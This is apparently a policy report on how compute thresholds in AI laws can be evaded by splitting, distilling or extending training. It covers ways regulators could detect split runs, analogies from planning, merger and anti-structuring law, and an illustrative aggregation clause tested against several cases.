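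Anthropic's definition of effective compute covers only gains in a pretrained model, and the company called the measurement an open research question. Reinforcement learning after pretraining fell under the six-month rule. As developers put more of their compute into those later stages, a growing part of each improvement falls under that rule rather than the effective-compute multiple, and the rule treats large and small gains alike.

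A baseline can also be a trend. For its threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace expected without significant help from AI. In July 2026 it clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasons that such a trend gives little cause to expect acceleration. The drawback for drafters is that a slowdown in one input, such as chips, could hide a large contribution from AI for as long as the slowdown lasted.

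### More capability without more training

A developer can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. It can let the model write longer chains of reasoning, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or build software around it that supplies tools and breaks a task into steps. None of the laws that use training thresholds counts inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce answers, as training when it serves a user.

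Behavioral tests of the model alone would also miss gains from better prompting, tools and ways of sampling answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues class these as changes to the system around the model, even though they may improve its performance. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 policy judged a model by what it could do after improvements, including tools and better prompts, that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training. The 2025 policy counted better prompting and surrounding software toward the six-month limit, and required evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could add.

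Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference compute into equivalent training compute, so that it would count toward a training threshold. Their baseline is the inference compute a model would normally use, which grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline is equivalent to about 100 times more training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where using 10^5 to 10^6 times the baseline is equivalent to 10^3 to 10^4 times more training compute.

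In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 operations for inference, but a developer uses 10^15. They count the excess as equal to 100 times more training, which brings the model's total to 10^26, ten times the EU threshold of 10^25. They describe the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The error does not change the answer for most tasks, because they say the gains would already have leveled off. For mathematics and coding, the extra order of magnitude could raise the total above 10^26.

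The unit is a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute per request, but the amount they treat as normal, 10^11 operations, is roughly what a model uses to generate one token. If the developer trained on 20 tokens for each parameter, a common ratio, the standard formula gives the model about 9 × 10^10 parameters, and a forward pass takes about 1.8 × 10^11 operations. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1.8 × 10^14, more than 1,000 times the normal amount. Applied literally, the rule would multiply the official compute of almost every language model by 100. A workable version would compare the number of tokens or attempts with those in an ordinary single answer.

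The exchange rates are also old, because they come from an analysis that Villalobos co-wrote in 2023, before developers sold models trained specifically to reason at length. The small model that Goemans and colleagues cite, which matched a version of o3-mini, is more recent evidence that extra inference can replace a great deal of training, but one case is not enough to establish a rate. The rate probably differs between models, since those trained to use long chains of reasoning should gain more from them.

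Pistillo and Villalobos see two practical limits to their proposal. The first is that extra inference makes every answer more expensive, so a company may find it a poor way to avoid a threshold. This applies less to a company that offers the costly setting only to customers with valuable problems, and hardly at all to an attacker who needs a single good answer. The second is the number of models the proposal could cover. In mathematics and coding, a 10^4-fold saving would put a model trained with 10^22 operations above the EU threshold, and hundreds of models were already above 10^23 at the end of 2024.

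A capability trigger can avoid the conversion by comparing complete configurations: the model, its tools and the largest amount of computation per answer that the company offers. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, generating ten times as many attempts improved results about as much as using five times the training compute. At that rate, a company that only increased the number of attempts tenfold would exceed a fourfold trigger. If it also released an update equivalent to 1.8 times the training compute, the combined gain would be about ninefold. Comparing configurations this way works while the company controls the service. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can choose how much computation to use for each answer, so the review has to test the model well beyond the settings the company would sell.

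## Finding out whether development has been split

An aggregation rule works only if the regulator knows which runs went into which models. If the regulator sees only the last stage of the hypothetical model C, it will count 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold.

### The records a reviewer needs

To add up the compute behind C, a reviewer first needs to know which models it was built from, including any teacher models if the rule covers distillation. The reviewer then needs logs of how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. The reviewer also needs to know who owns each developer, because three subsidiaries of one company could train A, B and C under different names.

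Erben and colleagues list the documents that providers should keep for the authorities, covering the cluster used in each training phase, its measured utilization, the method of estimating compute, the training time and the model's architecture. The list doesn't include the model's ancestors, so a provider could hand over all of this for C without mentioning B. A drafter who adopts the list should add ancestors to it, along with a cryptographic hash of each set of weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would let a reviewer confirm that B's training began from A's finished weights.

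EU law already gives the regulator access to much of this. Every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below 10^25, must keep technical documentation that includes the compute, training time and energy used, and must supply it on request. The Commission could therefore request this documentation for A, B and C even if all three were below 10^25. The American state laws require nothing similar from a developer that has not passed 10^26 and does not intend to.

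A reviewer who wants to act before the work is finished also needs early notice. Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider notify the authority when it commits chips to the main run. They place this between a few days and two weeks before training in one passage, and three to four weeks before in another. The provider would report again when training ends and when the model is final. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, confirms that a notification can be due before training is complete.

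Notice of a single training run would not reveal that it is part of a series. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider should give notice when it commits to a training program that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. If another company continues the training, the duty to give notice would arise once the combined total is reasonably certain to pass the threshold. To apply either rule, a reviewer needs the company's planning documents. Companies typically plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, so the chip budget from that period would show whether the company already intended to make B and C when it started A.

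### Checking what a developer reports

Erben and colleagues describe several ways to verify training compute but do not recommend a particular combination. They are concerned with providers that understate a run's compute or fail to declare the run. A company that splits a project may do neither, because it can report each part accurately and omit only the connection between them.

The easiest check is to compare a provider's estimate of training compute based on its chips with its estimate based on the model's size and data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study treats a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. Suppose the chip estimate for C covers all three stages, or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while the other estimate covers only the last stage. They differ by a factor of 5.5, which is below the study's threshold. If both estimates cover only the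 last stage, they agree.

The authority could make a third estimate from electricity use. With chips that draw 700 watts and perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the three stages would use about 53 gigawatt-hours, and the last stage alone about 10. The reviewer could see this difference in an electricity bill if it could separate training from the company's other computing. In the EU, the Commission can already demand the information for these comparisons, but the provider supplies it, so the check is better at finding mistakes than fraud.

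Cloud companies keep their own billing records. The number of chips a customer rented, how they were connected and how long they ran indicate whether the customer was probably training a large model, and set an upper limit on the compute it used. On 20,000 chips of the same kind, A would take about 87 days, B 43 and C 29. The cloud company would see about 159 days of heavy use, whatever the customer called each part, but not that B started from A's weights.

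A regulator would need new legal powers or voluntary cooperation to get these records. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the records themselves as proof of compliance. The records are less useful if a developer divides its work among several cloud companies or, like Google, is also the cloud company.

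Customer identification, similar to the checks banks make to prevent money laundering, would help detect development split among several cloud companies. Each cloud company would record who owns and controls its large customers and what they want the chips for, which could reveal that separate account holders have the same parent company. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses and payment details, as Seferis and Fist (2026) note in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, but finding the owners behind a company takes more work. The revoked Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version covering foreign customers of American cloud companies. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the EU AI Act provides legal authority for such a scheme.

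Identification would not connect two truly independent companies, such as Moonshot, which trained Kimi K2.5, and Cursor, which trained it further. The name on an account may also belong to an intermediary. Cursor, for example, used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform.

A register of large clusters would show who has enough chips to train a model above the threshold. It would help against chains because a company that trains in stages still needs a large cluster for each big stage. The register's own threshold has to be low enough to cover these clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent utilization, an unregistered cluster half that size could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days. A regulator could build part of a register from public announcements, such as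 Meta's about its purchase of 350,000 H100s, but would need new powers to require reports from cluster owners or chip sellers.

Training spread over many sites is harder to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that detecting it across cloud companies will be difficult unless the companies share information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registers that cover a cluster's memory as well as its speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to the institute's proposal for an international register.

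A regulator can also compare a model's performance with what scaling laws predict for its declared compute. A model that does much better than predicted may have undeclared ancestors. Suppose the company declares only 2 × 10^25 operations for C, but C performs like a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26. But Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training methods become about three times more efficient each year, so a company whose methods were a year and a half ahead of its rivals' would show about the same gap without having hidden anything.

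Student model D would be even harder to pick out, because less than a year of ordinary progress could produce the same 2.5-fold reduction in compute as distillation. Developers can also deliberately make a model underperform on tests. A high score for the declared compute is therefore weak evidence of splitting by itself, but it is a reason to ask for lineage records. A regulator can run this check on any released model without new powers.

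Whistleblowers can reveal things that chip records don't show, such as a discussion of how to divide a training budget. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Erben and colleagues leave it to the enforcement authority to decide whether that is enough. Employees can report only what they know, and engineers who continue training an existing model may see nothing unusual in it.

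The table lists inferences about what each check would reveal about A, B and C if one company made all three, if three subsidiaries made one each, or if three unrelated companies did.

| Check | One company | Three subsidiaries | Three unrelated companies | New powers needed in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Stages left out of one estimate | Little | Little | No |
| Cloud company data | Total chip use at that company | Little without customer identification | Nothing that links them | Yes, or voluntary cooperation |
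| Customer identification | Accounts at different cloud companies | The common parent | Nothing that links them | Yes |
| Register of large clusters | Capacity to make all three | Capacity, if the register names the parent | Capacity of each | Yes, for compulsory reports |
| Performance above that expected | A possible undeclared ancestor | The same | The same | No, for released models |
| Whistleblowers | The plan | The plan | Any agreement between them | Perhaps not |

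Only the last check directly shows that one run started from another's weights or that a company planned the runs together. Inspectors could get stronger proof of what a chip did from hardware that logs its activity and lets them verify it, but Erben and colleagues say the necessary technology is not available yet.

### An algorithm for finding split runs

Seferis and Fist try to automate the search. They define compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation, and describe three forms: running the parts one after another, running them at the same time on separate accounts, and disguising training as something else.

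Seferis and Fist's method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs. It also assumes that these companies record each customer's chips, running times and network traffic, verify customers' identities, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place.

The method first compares each job's total operations, operations per second and connection speed between machines with a limit for each. A job that reaches any of these limits counts as potential training, and one that reaches all three counts as training. The suggested limit on total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so that the parts of a divided run can still reach it.

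For each customer, the algorithm then checks every period in which that customer ran such jobs. It adds up the jobs that ran in sequence, then any parallel jobs that exchanged a lot of data, and then both kinds together. If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold or exceeds the speed limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection. A, B and C would each count as at least potential training, and their total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the company on the list.

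Seferis and Fist did not test the algorithm on data, so it has no measured accuracy or error rate. They argue for it case by case. For example, a developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity but can't reduce the compute the training needs, so the disguised run should still exceed the limits.

False alarms are a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist suggest. They would set the limit on computing speed so low that nobody could stay under it and train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of about 1,100 H100 chips. Any customer using more than that would be flagged, even one that only runs a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms partly because few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can rent 1,100 chips. The algorithm also adds up jobs without checking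 whether they share weights, so a company training ten unrelated models would look like one that had split a single project. An inspector would still have to ask for lineage records to tell them apart.

The method could also miss chains. It examines customers separately, so it would not link Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 with Cursor's. It relies on cloud records, which don't cover a developer's own data center unless the developer reports the same information. Seferis and Fist say the method would fail only for parallel training with almost no exchange of data, such as training the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them afterward.

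In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software can recognize model training. They took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, without looking at the customer's code or data. Their 1,404 runs covered training, running trained models and unrelated work such as rendering. In 421 of the runs, the training was deliberately disguised.

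The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed 1.1 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the cases that were not training runs. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld each type of disguise from the classifier until the test, average accuracy fell to 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. On the hardest cases, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

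Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when most jobs are not training. If a cloud company ran 100 training jobs and 10,000 others, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of the training jobs and wrongly flag about 306 of the others, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right. The experiments were also small. They used about 117 chip-hours in total, or five minutes per run on average, and no more than eight chips at once, while frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips for months. Longer runs might be easier to recognize because they provide more readings, but these experiments don't show that. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was training a model, without identifying the model or the weights it started from.

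### Whether developers have split projects to avoid review

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer deliberately keeping a model below a legal compute threshold. Erben and colleagues had no evidence that developers would exploit their lenient rule for mixtures of experts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says it is uncertain how likely developers are to try splitting a run among cloud companies.

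This lack of evidence means little so far, because the first laws with these thresholds became enforceable only in 2026 and few outsiders can check whether development has been split. Developers rarely publish enough to reconstruct a model's total compute. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed in mid-2025 that nobody had yet used enough compute in modifying a model to take on the systemic-risk duties. The rules for outside modifiers had therefore hardly applied to anyone.

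Developers may also have little to gain from splitting development. Current laws don't make them wait for permission, and the most advanced developers would have to accept a weaker model to stay below the thresholds. The incentive should be strongest for a company whose planned model is just above a threshold. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a public example of a long development chain involving two companies, but Cursor itself published the figure that shows how much training it added.

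### British solar farms just under 50 megawatts

Solar farms are easier to study because developers must state their size when they apply for planning permission. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm in England with a capacity above 50 megawatts was a nationally significant infrastructure project and needed approval from the national government. Smaller ones went to the local council. According to S&P Global, the national process took about three years and the local one took 12 to 18 months.

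Frankham's *6 months on Opportunities and risks for medium utility scale solar developers* (2026) reports that developers frequently designed projects at 49.9 megawatts to avoid the national process. A minister told Parliament in May 2025 that many developers were "artificially capping their capacity at just below the 50-megawatt threshold", according to Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025). The two accounts agree, but neither gives the number of projects sized just below the threshold.

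Economists measure clustering by estimating how many projects there would have been at each size without the rule. They sort the projects into size bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold, and compare the number the curve predicts near the threshold with the actual number. Suppose the curve predicts 16 farms between 45 and 50 megawatts and 14 between 50 and 55, but developers propose 58 and 1. That is 42 more farms than expected just below the 50-megawatt threshold and 13 fewer just above it. The other 29 extra farms must come from elsewhere, perhaps from larger projects that developers shrank or divided.

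The count alone does not show which of these happened. Cutting a 60-megawatt farm to 49.9 makes it smaller without segmenting it, but presenting a 99.8-megawatt farm as two may be segmentation. Some clustering could also arise without a legal threshold, since 50 is a round number and equipment comes in standard sizes. Developers may also prefer several smaller projects for business reasons. PV Tech's *UK large-scale post-subsidy pipeline soars 67% in just six months, topping 4.2GW* described six 50-megawatt sites as probably far less risky than one 300-megawatt project.

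A reviewer has to compare individual applications to find divided projects. In August 2022, Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications for two 49.9-megawatt farms on adjacent sites. They had the same agent and landowner, and the two applicant companies had the same address. The council asked whether it should handle them separately, as the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) records. Customer identification would give reviewers similar details about AI companies.

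Adjacent solar farms on one landowner's property can still be separate projects. TLT's *Adjacent solar developments ruled not to be a single NSIP* describes a case in which Mr Justice Mould found very little interdependence between a 2015 solar farm and one proposed in 2023. The two had different leaseholders and operators, and would run under separate conditions and for different periods. He ruled that the newer farm was a separate generating station, not an extension of the older one.

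Some disputes were about how to measure capacity. The Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312* records a letter to the national planning authority from a member of the public about a solar farm with a declared capacity of 49 megawatts and 205,656 panels. The person argued that so many panels probably meant more than 50 megawatts, and asked whether limits in the grid connection also counted. An average rating above 243 watts per panel would put the farm over that threshold. According to the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Mr Grubb*, government policy later measured capacity by the output of the inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid. A farm's panels can therefore have a combined rating above 50 megawatts while the farm stays below the threshold, much as a model can fall below a compute threshold if the law excludes some of the operations used to develop it.

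The government raised the threshold to 100 megawatts from 31 December 2025, as Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure Planning Order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold* (2025) reported. If the cluster moves from 49.9 megawatts to 99.9, the threshold probably caused the clustering, but if many projects stay near 50, other reasons probably mattered too. The government planned to monitor whether projects cluster below the new threshold, according to Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025).

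The same method would work poorly for AI models because there are so few large ones. Suppose developers release ten models a year with between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. One or two would normally fall between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26. Four or more would fall there by chance about one year in eighteen, so four out of ten would be only suggestive. Estimates of training compute can also be 30 percent too high or too low, enough to move any of those four to the other side of the threshold.

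## Writing an aggregation clause and testing it

Statistics will rarely show that a developer has divided a project, and few outsiders can see the records that would show it. The trigger therefore has to specify in advance which work developers must add together. Its drafter has to decide whose work counts, over what period, against which baseline, and how much small or independent work to exclude.

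### Whose work to count

The narrowest clause counts only the work of one legal entity. It is easy to apply because that entity has all the records, but a parent company can avoid it by splitting the work between subsidiaries. Including affiliates closes that gap with little extra work, because corporate groups already consolidate their accounts. California and New York pool affiliates' revenue for the $500 million test, and their legislatures could apply the same wording to compute.

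The clause also needs a few words to cover contractors. The lifecycle rule in the European Commission's guidelines already covers work done on the provider's behalf, so it would still cover C's reinforcement learning if an outside laboratory did it. If one company has another develop a whole model and then sells that model, the seller is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

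Companies that are unrelated on paper but have an arrangement between them are harder to deal with. This problem has arisen under the American Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), a law firm's article, describes investors in the late 1980s who each had an investment bank buy shares in a target company for them. The investor's and the bank's shares together exceeded the filing threshold, then $15 million, but the rules didn't combine purchases by unrelated buyers. The investor and the bank had agreed that the bank's shares could pass to the investor later. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent and obtained settlements.

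Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership instead. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, and a partnership it formed with two financial institutions bought more. No partner held half of the partnership, so it had no parent company under the rules and did not have to file. Beazer later bought out the other two partners on terms they had negotiated beforehand, and in 1992 it agreed to pay a $760,000 penalty.

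A drafter could apply the same reasoning to a laboratory that trains B under its own name for the owner of A. If the owner of A pays for the run, bears the loss from a failed run and has a right to the weights, the laboratory is working for that owner. If the laboratory takes the risk and sells B to its own customers, it is a separate developer.

A clause limited to affiliates, contractors and partners would still leave out Moonshot and Cursor, because Cursor developed its models for itself. To cover successive developers, the clause has to count all the compute that went into the weights, whoever used it, and specify separately who owes the duties. The obvious choice is the developer whose work takes the total past the threshold. That developer needs a figure for the earlier compute, either from its predecessor or from a default such as the one the Commission supplies.

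### Over what period

Laws often use annual totals because companies report annually. For training compute, annual totals would encourage companies to postpone some training runs until the next year. If the company trained A in December and B and C the following January, the totals would be 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, both below the threshold.

The American ban on structuring cash transactions uses a twelve-month period only to set the punishment. The maximum prison term rises from five years to ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. A time window suits cash better than compute, because cash passes through a bank, while the benefit of compute stays in the model's weights.

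A clause that counts compute without a time limit can cover models that predate the law, whose developers may not have kept records. The EU gave providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. The European Commission also does not expect them to retrain those models, or to recover information about old training data if that would be disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. A drafter could similarly count old compute but accept a documented estimate.

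The clause must also specify when the duty begins. Under merger law, a buyer that plans from the start to pass the threshold can still buy shares up to it, then file and wait for clearance before buying the rest. A similar AI rule would let the company train A and B freely, as long as it notified the regulator before starting C. This rule is simple, but the regulator would learn of the project only when most of the work was finished. Counting planned stages from the start would give earlier notice but lead to disputes over what the company had planned.

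### Which baseline, and what to exempt

A first review needs no baseline, because the running total starts at zero. Percentage exemptions should compare the total of all additions with the first model in the chain. If each addition is compared only with the model before it, a series of small additions can stay exempt even when their total is large. For repeat reviews, the baseline should be the last model that had a full review.

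An exemption for small additions of compute can be relative or absolute. The Commission's one-third test is relative, and its stated purpose is to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, which takes little compute. But a relative exemption grows with the model's training compute. An outsider could add 1.6 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 and remain below a third, although the addition alone exceeds the American threshold.

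An absolute floor stays fixed, and a developer can check it against its own cloud bill. The lower the floor, the more independent companies it would take to pass the threshold without any of them owing a duty. Starting from A's 6 × 10^25, it would take 41 companies with a floor of 10^24 and nine with a floor of 5 × 10^24, if each added just under the floor. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chip rental needed to reach each floor would cost about $700,000 and $3.5 million respectively.

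Separate products that one company builds from the same model should also be counted apart unless the company merges them.

### Judging by purpose or by effect

A list of the work that counts toward a threshold will never cover every arrangement, so many laws add a general rule against avoidance. Such a rule can depend on why someone divided the work, what the divided work amounts to, or both.

The federal ban on structuring transactions, section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, depends on purpose. It applies to anyone who, "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", structures a transaction with one or more financial institutions, helps someone else do so, or attempts it. A copy of the Code current through Public Law 119-99 has the same opening words.

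In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that structuring was itself illegal, not just that banks had to report large cash transactions. Congress responded the same year by deleting the word "willfulness", according to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is the week's takings commits no offense.

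Merger law considers both purpose and effect. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), 16 CFR 801.90, requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and to apply the act to "the substance of the transaction". HSF Kramer quoted the same wording as current in May 2026.

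The best-known recent case is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. Toshiba needed to record the proceeds by 31 March, too soon for a merger filing to clear. It sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon one nonvoting share and a set of options for about $6 billion. Canon filed, waited for clearance and exercised the options in December. The government argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because the special company could neither gain nor lose from how the business performed. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle, so no judge ruled on the theory.

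Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff concluded from the case that a legitimate business reason is no defense if the benefit came from avoiding or delaying the filing, as Toshiba's did. They also concluded that buying shares worth less than the threshold breaks no rule, even if the buyer's only aim is to escape review, because the purchase really is below the threshold.

Under EU environmental law, the test for project splitting is its effect. The directive on environmental impact assessment requires governments to assess certain large projects, including overhead power lines of at least 220 kilovolts that are more than 15 kilometers long. The EU's Court of Justice considered a line that crossed a border, with less than 15 kilometers of it in one of the countries. The court required that country to assess the project anyway, holding that the directive's purpose "cannot be circumvented by the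 splitting of projects" (judgment reproduced by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental agreements). A national border had divided the line, so the court did not need to find that anyone meant to evade the rule.

British courts have applied the EU principle with limits. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* reports that in *Burridge v Breckland* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that a renewable energy plant and a heat and power plant about a kilometer away were one project because a pipe would carry fuel from one to the other. In *Larkfleet*, the same court held that two sets of works don't become a single project just because they affect the environment together. Hawkins's *Case law when two developments constitute a single project* says each then needs an assessment that takes account of the other. *Environmental impact assessment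 recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment*, from the law firm Brodies, describes the test as whether a development is an integral part of "an inevitably more substantial development".

Under a pure purpose test, the regulator would usually lose against the company that made A, B and C, because developers train in stages for ordinary reasons and could document them. Under the EU approach, the company's reasons would not matter. The merger rule would require evidence of an avoidance motive, but it would help the regulator if, for example, the company had postponed a notification by putting C's weights in a shell company.

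A rule that looks past a deal's form to its substance must still define what counts, because it won't reach a deal if what changed hands doesn't count. In a December 2025 deal, for example, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to the chipmaker Groq's technology and hired many of its key employees. Under the FTC's long-standing position, neither a nonexclusive license nor the hiring of staff requires a filing. Senators Warren and Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the structure might be an avoidance device. HSF Kramer replies that Groq remains in business and can license its technology to others, so the deal is what it appears to be. This is a law firm's argument, but it follows from the FTC staff's own reading.

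The same would happen with D. If a law doesn't count the teacher's training, D is in substance a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, whatever the company's motive. A general avoidance rule can deal with shell companies and postponed filings, but the drafter still has to decide whether to count teachers, merged weights and synthetic data.

A drafter can use effect to decide who owes a review and purpose to decide who deserves a penalty. A developer that crosses the threshold unintentionally would then face only the review. One that planned around it would also face a fine, and the risk of that fine gives its employees and lawyers a reason to object to the plan.

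### An example clause and five tests

The following clause combines these choices for a threshold of 10^26 operations. It is an illustration, not the text of any law or proposal.

1. A model's compute is the total of all operations that anyone has used to train it, to produce private synthetic data for it, and to train the earlier models whose weights or outputs went into it. Shared operations count once.
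2. A model draws on another model's outputs if its developer deliberately collected more than a set number of tokens of them for training.
3. A developer owes the duties for a model above 10^26 operations if it has contributed at least 5 × 10^24 of them since the last full review of a model in the lineage. Work by its affiliates, its contractors and anyone following a common plan with it counts as its own.
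4. The duties begin when the developer plans the work that will take the total past the threshold, or learns that the total will pass it.
5. If a developer divides work or postpones a filing for the purpose of avoiding the duties, the regulator applies them as if it had not, and may impose a fine.

The table compares this clause with the rules from earlier sections on five cases, all at a threshold of 10^26. "Covered" means that someone owes the duties for the finished model, and "missed" includes work that a rule was never meant to address. The four steps and the two modifiers start from a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the modifiers are unrelated companies. In the last case, a hospital adds 1 percent to the compute of a published model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 operations, which takes the total just past the threshold. This fine-tuning should not trigger the duties.

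| Rule | A to C | Four steps of just under 15% | Two modifiers, 30% each | Student D | Hospital adding 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, as worded | Covered | Covered, unless a court treats each step as immaterial | Missed | Missed | Free |
| Running total of everyone's compute | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed | Wrongly covered |
| Running total plus teachers' training | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Wrongly covered |
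| 15%, each addition against the model before it | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed | Free |
| 15%, all additions against the first model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed | Free |
| Commission's method | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the "original model" is the first one | Missed | Free |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning rule | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Free |
| Every student of a teacher above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered | Free |
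| Fourfold gain over the last model reviewed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Free |
| All work by a developer with one model above 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered | Free |
| Example clause | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Free |

The fourfold rule has the simplest row because the chains are short. Each chain multiplies A's compute by less than two, and D is weaker than C. The fourfold rule would matter over a longer series of releases, and for gains that don't appear in the compute total.

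A "free" entry in the hospital column can also depend on what earlier developers added. Under the rule that compares all additions with the first model, the hospital is not covered if it is the only modifier. But if two earlier companies had each added 7 percent, the hospital's 1 percent would take the additions to just over 15 percent, and it would be covered only because it came last. The example clause avoids this because its floor applies to each developer's own contribution.

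The example clause passes all five tests because its parts were chosen to pass them, so other cases are a better check. It would cover a drug company that used 6 × 10^24 operations, about $4.2 million at 2024 prices, to teach a large public model to read laboratory reports, which probably isn't worth a full review. It would also cover a modest student model with a very large teacher model. It would miss nine independent companies that each stayed just under the floor, and any model that needed fewer operations because its developer found a better method. Raising the floor to 7 × 10^24 would exempt the drug company and still cover D, but then six independent companies could together exceed the threshold while each stayed under the floor.

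### What it costs to count too much

The simplest way to stop evasion is to count everything and exempt nobody. The main argument against this is that so many people modify models. At one working day each, the 80,000 Llama derivatives that Pistillo and Villalobos counted in December 2024 would have taken about 350 officials a year. Most were far below 10^26, but a single popular public model above the threshold could produce thousands of filings.

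The regulator would learn little from those filings, because most fine-tuning barely changes a model's general capabilities. A compute count can't identify the exceptions, because a harmless adjustment and a dangerous one can take the same number of operations. The European Commission accordingly says its one-third test makes modifiers into providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

An aggregation clause that counts too much compute can also damage the records it depends on. If a developer adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25, the duties apply if it names the parent model but not if it claims to have trained from scratch. Heavier duties give developers a stronger reason to hide a model's ancestry, and few of the checks available to regulators would reveal it.

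One remedy is to set separate thresholds for record-keeping and review. Anyone who publishes a modified model above a low compute threshold would have to state its parent and the operations added, which takes minutes if the developer kept its logs. Only contributions above the review floor would need an assessment, and the duties for those can be limited to what changed, as the EU does for ordinary general-purpose models. *Larkfleet* suggests a similar compromise, in which each developer assesses its own model but must account for the parent's known risks.

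### Whether compute thresholds are worth repairing

Some critics think the effort is misplaced. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which says that "many improvements dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored" by thresholds. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold gives providers a reason to get below it without making their models less dangerous.

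Ball made a broader case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in spring 2024, a year before he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers. He compared AI rules with American banking law, which imposes more duties on larger banks. Companies generally want to grow, so few will stay small to avoid regulation. But developers already want to cut compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. He cited a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

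Ball also saw no good way to update the threshold. If legislators raise it to follow the most advanced models, it covers only a few large companies that already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, cheaper chips will eventually make much of the industry subject to it. He preferred existing law, technical standards and better testing practices, though he accepted reporting requirements for the largest runs.

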